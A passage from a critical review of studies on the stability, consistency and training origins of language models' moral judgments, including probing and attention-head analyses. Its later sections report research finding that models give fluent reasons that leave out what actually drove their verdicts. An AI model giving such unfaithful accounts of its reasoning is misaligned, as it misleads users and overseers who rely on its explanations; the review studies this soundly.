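The researchers attribute the average for the three smallest changes, 7.5%, to the models' ordinary inconsistency, which they estimate at 8.3%. That estimate is too high for this comparison. It is the share of unedited posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas the 7.5% compares one run on an edited post with the majority of those three. If a model's verdict varies between two options, another run on the unedited post would differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs fail to be unanimous. The baseline is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, so the small edits probably did have a slight effect. Not all of them were clearly irrelevant, since one removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post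 about body image.

The third-person retellings changed far more verdicts, but the models were also asked a different question. For the original posts, they chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For the retellings, they had to say whether "the main person" was at fault. Some of the 27.3% may therefore come from the new labels rather than the change of narrator.

Of the changes in the table, the admission of a bad habit comes closest to a relevant new fact. It changed 12.1% of verdicts, while a trivial detail changed 6.9%. The measure D is the rate of change for relevant facts minus the rate for irrelevant ones, which is about 0.05 if we count only verdicts. That is low, but even a perfect judge would score well below 1 here, because a habit of overreacting doesn't necessarily change who was at fault this time.

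### Changing the form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied the instructions instead of the posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a block of text that the model reads before the user's message, changed 22.5%. Giving the models only the post, with no instructions, changed 55.0%. Over the full sample of 1,200 texts, which included edited posts, 35.7% of verdicts matched across these three protocols.

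The researchers conclude that the form of the question matters more than anything they did to the stories, but their choice of texts exaggerates the difference. For the experiment on instructions, they chose equal numbers of texts with each of the four kinds of verdict. In the whole collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed most often. The experiment on instructions therefore contained many more fragile cases than the experiment on content, and it would have produced more changes even if instructions and content mattered equally.

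Another weakness of the 55.0% figure is that the models wrote free-form advice when they had no instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini then sorted that advice into verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time on the exact category, though much more often on whether the narrator shared the blame. Even so, the advice clearly differed from the responses that began with a verdict. It mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions, and on the full sample it blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when the instructions asked for a verdict first. The tone of a model's moral response can evidently depend on what someone asks for, whatever the dilemma.

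Four reasoning models did little better, changing 19.4% of their verdicts. Three of them showed their reasoning, and in just under half of those texts the model rechecked its conclusion. Where a model rechecked under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed across them 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never rechecked. The models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases led to both the rechecking and the disagreement, so the rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement.

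### A bad smell before the dilemma

Psychologists have reported that shoppers are more helpful near a pleasant smell and that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models. They selected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed each story or image before an unrelated moral question.

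Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow moral rules and more likely to judge other people's conduct harshly. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, which became more than 30 points less likely to choose the rule-following act in cases with a clear right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But neutral and pleasant stories also lowered its score. No model scored much more than 10 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones, so roughly two-thirds of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind.

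The stories were also much longer than the questions in one of the three collections, averaging 941 characters compared with 57. The effects were smaller and less regular in the longer Reddit posts. Images had much weaker effects than stories, of one or two points at most. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, often showed no statistically significant effect.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. Letting them reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In its reasoning about a dilemma that followed a story about a messy roommate, Qwen3 4B wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". It was predicting what someone would do after a day like that instead of deciding what they should do. This is a poor way to settle a moral question, but the model wasn't ignoring the text.

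### Three questions about one lie

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report that models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons, even when the situation and the ethical theory stayed the same. For each of four scenarios, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They gave the prompts to three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair of answers within a set of three for conflicts.

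The 78% comes from one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. In that scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The published tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

The three prompts are about different actions, although the researchers describe them as differing only in phrasing. In one prompt, lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In the other two, telling the truth would put a rule above the mother's welfare. All three include the question "Is this morally correct?", but "this" means lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the others, so a consistent model should answer the first prompt one way and the other two the opposite way.

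GPT-OSS-20B called the lie morally defensible in its first reply, called rigid truth-telling morally questionable in its second, and said in its third that lying could be justified. All three answers excuse the lie, yet Nokhiz and colleagues count two of the three pairs as conflicting. In an example from Llama, one answer says that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other says that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers treat this as a conflict because the two statements differ in meaning, although statements with different meanings can both be true.

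Some of the utilitarian prompts change the facts. In one prompt about library funding, small rural branches serve people who have no other internet access. In another, dividing the money evenly would leave the busy branches overwhelmed and reduce library use across the city. A utilitarian ought to give these claims different weight and might well change her recommendation. Nokhiz and colleagues would count some such changes as incoherence, but they could equally be problem-sensitivity.

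Some of the conflicts in the study may be real. Llama wrote that dismissing a remorseful employee could be the only right option if the company valued strict adherence to its rules. In another answer, it wrote that exploring alternatives first was crucial. But these answers conflict only if following company policy rules out looking for alternatives, which Llama hadn't said. The study therefore doesn't establish how often these models contradict themselves. To find out, researchers would need prompts that ask about the same action and supply the same facts, and a stricter test of contradiction.

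### Where the results disagree

Sauter and Schirmer regard a shift caused by the victims' screams as sensitivity to context, while Shaw and colleagues regard a shift caused by a foul smell as bias. Both teams used dilemmas from MoralChoice, and in both studies the unpleasant material made most models more willing to break the rule. So some of the shift that Sauter and Schirmer attribute to the victims' suffering could come from unpleasant words alone. Researchers could test this by adding an equally vivid description of suffering that breaking the rule would not relieve. Both teams also tested GPT-4.1, so researchers could already compare the two effects in one model.

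The results for irrelevant details also disagree. A long unrelated story had large effects on some small models, but a trivial edit to a Reddit post changed few verdicts, and the larger models in the MORPH-1K study listed much the same moral features despite noise. Differences in model size and in the amount of added text could explain most of the disagreement. A list of features is also less likely to change than a choice between two closely matched options.

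The effect of reasoning also varied across the studies. Reasoning made little difference to the shifts in Contextual MoralChoice, reduced the effect of distracting stories in a small model, and left Reddit verdicts nearly as unstable as they were without it. In Himmelreich's experiment, the reasoning models varied less with the wording than GPT-4o did in the lever case and more in the footbridge case. None of the five studies used a model newer than late 2025, so current models may behave differently.

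### Steady reasons and unsteady verdicts

Kasat and colleagues found that justifications scored almost the same in every dilemma, while these experiments found that verdicts could change with the phrasing of a question. One model can show both patterns, because a justification's Kohlberg stage doesn't depend on the verdict it supports. A model that keeps citing the same values but has no settled way of weighing them may change its verdict because of a small feature of the prompt.

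Nokhiz and colleagues print six answers from Llama as worked examples, two each about the mother with dementia, the libraries and the employee, and these include justifications of this sort. Five begin with a statement that the situation is complex or a moral dilemma. Four contain a sentence that starts with "Ultimately" and makes the decision depend on something such as the company's values or the need to protect the mother from harm. The details come from each case, but the framework hardly changes and could support either verdict. This is close to what Kasat and colleagues suspected, though six answers from a small model released in 2024 can't show how common the pattern is.

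*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how confident the justifications sound, as well as recording the verdicts. The researchers counted confident words such as "clearly" and subtracted hedging words such as "perhaps". Retelling the dilemmas in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts but raised the average confidence score by only 0.082 per 100 words, which is one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words. The researchers call this increase substantial, but a reader would never notice it in a one-paragraph explanation. Larger changes in individual explanations could have cancelled out in the average.

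One of their cases also shows the reasons the models gave. A man's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he tried to nudge her out of it, and she was upset. His post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post was edited to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek said he should have respected her autonomy.

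The quoted reasons don't mention the fact that changed between the two versions, his confidence that he had done nothing wrong. He had nudged her in both. Most readers would still find nothing wrong with the reasons, because they fit the facts and support the new verdict. A justification can therefore be specific to the case and agree with the verdict, yet leave out what led the model to that verdict. Neither a stage score nor a check that the reasons support the conclusion would reveal the omission.

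To detect it, researchers have to change a fact and record both the verdict and the reasons. Samway and colleagues varied the size of the groups in their self-driving car cases and found that both the verdicts and the reasons changed. Shaw and colleagues also used a classifier to identify the moral foundations in the models' explanations of Reddit posts, but their main results concern the verdicts. For a fuller test, researchers could use Contextual MoralChoice and ask each model to defend its choice about the gang leader, first with strangers as the hostages and then with its own family. If a model chose to kill him more often when the hostages were its family, but said both times that it was saving innocent lives, its verdict would depend on a fact that its justification left out.

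## Evidence from training and from inside the models

Kasat and colleagues use training to explain why a model's stated reasons might have little to do with its verdict. Developers train chatbots on ratings from people or other models, and these raters reward answers that talk about human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm. As a causal claim, moral ventriloquism means that models learn from this training to produce such language whenever they are given a moral dilemma, whether or not their decisions depend on it.

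The main rival explanation is that models learn to talk this way during pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Much of the published discussion of Heinz and the trolley problem presumably comes from textbooks and philosophy essays, which are full of talk about rights and principles. Finished chatbots would score at high Kohlberg stages under either explanation, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone which is right. They need to compare models that have learned from ratings with models that haven't.

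### How a slight preference becomes a habit

After pretraining, most chatbots go through two more kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which a rater preferred one answer to another. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate model to predict the raters' preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted scores without its behavior changing too much. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but doesn't need the separate model.

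Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a standard formula for the ideal result of this process:

new probability of answer y to prompt x ∝ old probability × exp(β × r(x, y))

r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and β is how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose a model is equally likely to defend Heinz by appealing to human dignity or to his wife's need for the drug, and 60% of raters prefer the appeal to dignity. Under the usual method of turning comparisons into rewards, the two rewards differ by the logarithm of 60/40. Training then multiplies the odds of an appeal to dignity, which started at 1 to 1, by (60/40)^β. If β is 10, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the model would appeal to dignity 98% of the time.

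*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained on people's preferences can end up choosing one synonym over another nearly every time, even if those people hardly care which one it uses.

So if raters slightly prefer moral language, training could produce a very uniform style. But the reward in the formula depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If raters prefer answers that use the facts of the case, training will amplify that preference just as strongly. Moral ventriloquism therefore occurs only if raters reward talk of rights even when it is irrelevant, for example in a dilemma about helping a friend move house. Kasat and colleagues didn't analyse any ratings to see whether raters do this.

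### No model without preference training

They compared finished models, sorting the thirteen into three sizes and three types of training, which they call Base-RLHF, coding-tuned and reasoning-tuned. They then used an analysis of variance to check whether scores differed more between groups than expected from the variation within groups.

Model size had a small but statistically significant effect, explaining about 5% of the variance in stage scores (F(2,229) = 6.05, p = 0.003, η² = 0.05). Training type had no significant effect (p = 0.065) and explained only about 2% of the variance, calculated from the published F value, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that training is the cause.

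This isn't a refutation, though, because the researchers don't identify any of the thirteen models as having had only pretraining. They use "Base-RLHF" for general-purpose chatbots, and the coding and reasoning models are also finished products. The three groups should score about the same if preference training teaches models to talk about rights and all thirteen had some of it, but also if the models learned that language in pretraining.

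The paper draws opposite conclusions from these comparisons. The main text calls RLHF the primary mechanism behind the models' post-conventional language. But the caption to a chart of stages by training type reports "nearly identical post-conventional distributions" and concludes that the training procedure doesn't affect how models frame their moral answers. The data support neither conclusion, because the comparisons don't include a model without preference training.

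Even the effect of size is doubtful. The analysis treats 234 scores as separate observations, but they come from only thirteen models, and each model's size is the same for all eighteen of its scores. A rough recalculation from the thirteen published averages, with the closed models' sizes taken from the paper's charts, gives an F of about 1.35 and a p-value of about 0.3.

The researchers also found that large reasoning-tuned models scored higher than other large models (p = 0.039). That difference depends on Qwen3-235B Thinking, which scored 6.00. The other large reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, scored 5.33, slightly below the average of 5.43 for the three large general chatbots.

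Their remaining evidence is the coding model's sparser moral vocabulary, which they attribute to its lighter moral training. However, coding-tuned answers were also shorter, averaging 198 words against 241 for general chatbots, and the chart of moral vocabulary counts the distinct words in each response, a count that tends to be lower in shorter texts. The Llama models and GPT-4o are general chatbots, yet they came near the bottom of the same chart. With only one named coding model, it's hard to tell what its training contributed.

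### The same model before and after training

A better approach is to test one model at several points during its training. None of the experiments below scored a model's justifications for several dilemmas before and after preference training, so they test only parts of the hypothesis.

Dierking and colleagues tested how far the effects of one-sided training carry over to other questions. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, each towards one end of one value, and left all the questions about work and family out of the training.

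With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the unseen questions. They also did so on questions about work and family, even when they had originally leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' free-form answers shifted as well. RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini also moved the models towards the trained side.

The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when prompted to. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. Extra training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability, and the models mostly kept their new default answers.

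These results show that training on some topics can determine how a model responds to others, as moral ventriloquism requires. However, this training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary preference training mixes many aims. The experiment also suggests that Kasat and colleagues could have tested whether each model can write a Stage 2 or Stage 4 defence of Heinz when asked. The same test would be useful for the model judges, because if preference training made models worse at recognising lower-stage reasoning, the judges could be missing it in the answers they score.

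Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through a more ordinary training process. They used real users' prompts to write 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint they collected five answers to every question and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue.

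Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early, and the direction depended on the examples. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. The researchers suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model can apparently learn neutrality by imitating another model's answers, without any rater preferring it.

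Preference training on a popular dataset then had what Bhatia and colleagues call minimal effects, although some were fairly large. For example, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Neutrality fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 for all three methods on all three topics they report. This suggests that, at least in this experiment, preference training made the stock answer that weighs both sides and commits to neither less common.

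The researchers attribute the limited effect to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stances and so gave the model little to learn. When they built a dataset in which the stances differed, preference training could change the models' values. Comparing preferred and rejected answers to moral questions in the same way would directly test the first step of moral ventriloquism. If the preferred answers contain no more talk of rights than the rejected ones, the models probably didn't learn it from ratings.

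Neither experiment shows whether a model's answers became more alike. Bhatia and colleagues averaged the five answers to each question, so an even split between support and opposition could come from five hesitant answers or from a mix of firm ones.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, and that most models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. A model with that bias might answer "no" both when asked whether Heinz should steal the drug and when asked whether he should leave it alone.

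*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, the biases seem to come from something in the chatbot training rather than from fine-tuning in general. This is probably the closest evidence for Kasat and colleagues' general suspicion, because a model with a habit of saying "no" does so regardless of the dilemma. But the habit is in the verdicts rather than the reasoning, and the comparison doesn't separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning.

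*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found another effect of this kind in three open models. During fine-tuning, the models became more likely to call a side effect intentional if it was harmful than if it was helpful. People show the same bias, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. Copying the pretrained model's activity into a single critical layer of the fine-tuned model removed the bias, so the change that produced it was quite localized.

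Researchers could test moral ventriloquism itself by giving the six dilemmas to the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. A pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it, so the prompt would need a few example answers. These examples should not be about morality, because the model might copy their moral language.

### Directions for care and loyalty

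Studies of a model's internal activity can show whether it distinguishes moral problems that it discusses in similar language. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word in a text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked in these numbers for five of the six moral foundations, all except liberty. They studied seven pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions.

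They began with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set about breaches of social convention, and recorded the activity at the last word of each scenario. To get a direction for care, they took the average activity for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for a comparison set:

care direction = average activity (care) − average activity (comparison)

They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation, without showing the models the labels. They scored each post by how far the model's activity pointed along the care direction. If the direction had captured something general about care, posts labelled "care" should score higher than posts about ordinary social norms.

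All five directions passed this test in all seven pretrained models. The two groups of scores were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart. The researchers describe the foundations as highly separable, which overstates the weaker results. For those results, we can conclude only that a labelled post would outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also measured each direction at the layer where it worked best.

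These directions existed before instruction tuning, which changed them. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, while the separation for all five foundations shrank in the smallest Qwen model. If tuning had taught the models to give the same moral reasoning for every dilemma and erased the internal differences, we would expect the separation to shrink in every case rather than grow in some.

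Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions could affect answers by adding each one to the model's activity while it filled in a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved towards that foundation roughly in proportion to the amount added. This is stronger evidence than Huang and colleagues got from their probes, which could only read out information that a model may never use. But the test, like Sauter and Schirmer's steering experiment, shows only that a direction can influence a model's answers, not that the model relies on that direction when it discusses Heinz.

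The directions may also partly reflect subject matter. Stories about loyalty tend to mention teams, families and countries, while stories about care tend to mention injuries. A model could separate the two by topic and still reason about both the same way.

### Moral content or the word "morally"

When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a part of the model might be responding to moral content, to the need to judge someone's conduct by any standard, or only to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

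The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, one better and one worse. These are some of their examples, slightly shortened:

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
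| No conduct to judge | Winning a village raffle | Losing a village raffle |

Other pairs were about aesthetics, evidence, or the quality of something, such as a harvest. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the main set, and the researchers kept 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed. The raffle pair comes from a later set that language models checked.

The researchers then added either "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and had 14 open models complete the sentence. Both versions came after two example sentences. The researchers scored each completion by adding the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".

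To find out which parts of the model produced the judgment, they examined its attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced the output of one head with its output for the better phrase. The resulting change in the score was that head's effect. They repeated this for every head and divided each effect by the total:

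share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

If copying one head's output changes the score by 0.02, and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.40, that head's share is 5%. Almost every head had a larger raw effect on the moral phrases than on the original comparison phrases, so comparing raw effects instead of shares would have made half or more of the heads look specialized for morality.

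The researchers had already used a separate set of phrases to pick ten heads in each model that seemed to be involved in moral judgment. On the new pairs, these heads had about the same share for moral judgments as for judgments about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, whether or not the pair concerned morality. The models therefore seem to use much the same mechanisms for moral judgments as for the other kinds.

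Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activity that a second network learns to identify. The features that had seemed moral were mostly responding to the word "morally". On "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", their activity was 70% to 99% as high as on a real moral question. Without the word, they were almost inactive, even on moral phrases. Researchers who label part of a model as moral therefore need to check whether it still responds without moral vocabulary, just as a judge of Kohlberg stages should look past the word "rights".

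The models could usually tell the kinds of problem apart, but this information had only a small effect on their verdicts. When the researchers gave them example sentences and asked them to complete "is a matter of", their top choice among the five standards matched the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. In eight smaller models, the researchers located a direction associated with moral words and removed or swapped it. In seven of these models, this weakened the moral judgments by 2% to 11% and affected the other judgments less or not at all.

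A model can use the same components for different dilemmas and still respond to the facts of each. The ten heads paid particular attention to the words that differed between the two phrases, such as "comforting" and "mocking". Copying the heads' output from one phrase to the other changed the answer because the phrases had produced different activity.

The comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models is more directly relevant to moral ventriloquism. On the original moral phrases, tuning hardly changed how the effect was divided among the heads, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If the method of judging comes mostly from pretraining, preference training could still have added a way of explaining those judgments. The experiment can't test that, because the models only completed short phrases and wrote no explanations. The tuned models also didn't receive the phrases in their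 usual chat format. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the large models in Kasat and colleagues' study.

### Whether the stated reasons caused the answer

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The reasons quoted for the edited Earl Grey post were not faithful, because none mentioned the narrator's confidence.

Kasat and colleagues cite two studies that found unfaithful explanations. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give fluent explanations that misrepresented why they had chosen an answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that models trained to reason before answering still did this. According to Kasat and colleagues, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.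 Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less faithful.

These findings are a good reason not to take a high-stage justification as proof of high-stage reasoning. But they also weaken Kasat and colleagues' argument from uniform justifications. If a model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its verdicts, we can't infer much about its reasoning from how repetitive they are.

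Kasat and colleagues suggest that training gives models moral rhetoric independently of the process that makes their decisions. But they also found a strong association between the stage of a model's reasoning and the action it chose, which is hard to reconcile with complete independence. Some of that association could come from the dilemmas, if a famous case prompts both a familiar verdict and a familiar argument for it. Measuring the association within each dilemma would exclude that possibility.

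An explanation can also be only partly unfaithful. A hint in the prompt might influence a model's answer while the answer still depends on the reasons the model gives. So showing that a model left out one influence doesn't establish that its stated reasons had no effect.

Researchers could test whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdict by pausing it after it writes the reasons, changing one of them, and letting it continue to a verdict. For example, if the model writes that Heinz's wife will die without the drug, researchers could change this to say that she has hay fever and will recover without it. A model that relies on its written reasons should then recommend theft less often. If it recommends theft just as often, the sentence about her death probably didn't affect the verdict, although the edit might also have had no effect because it contradicts the story in the prompt. Researchers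 could check for this by making the same change in the story and leaving the written reasons as they were.
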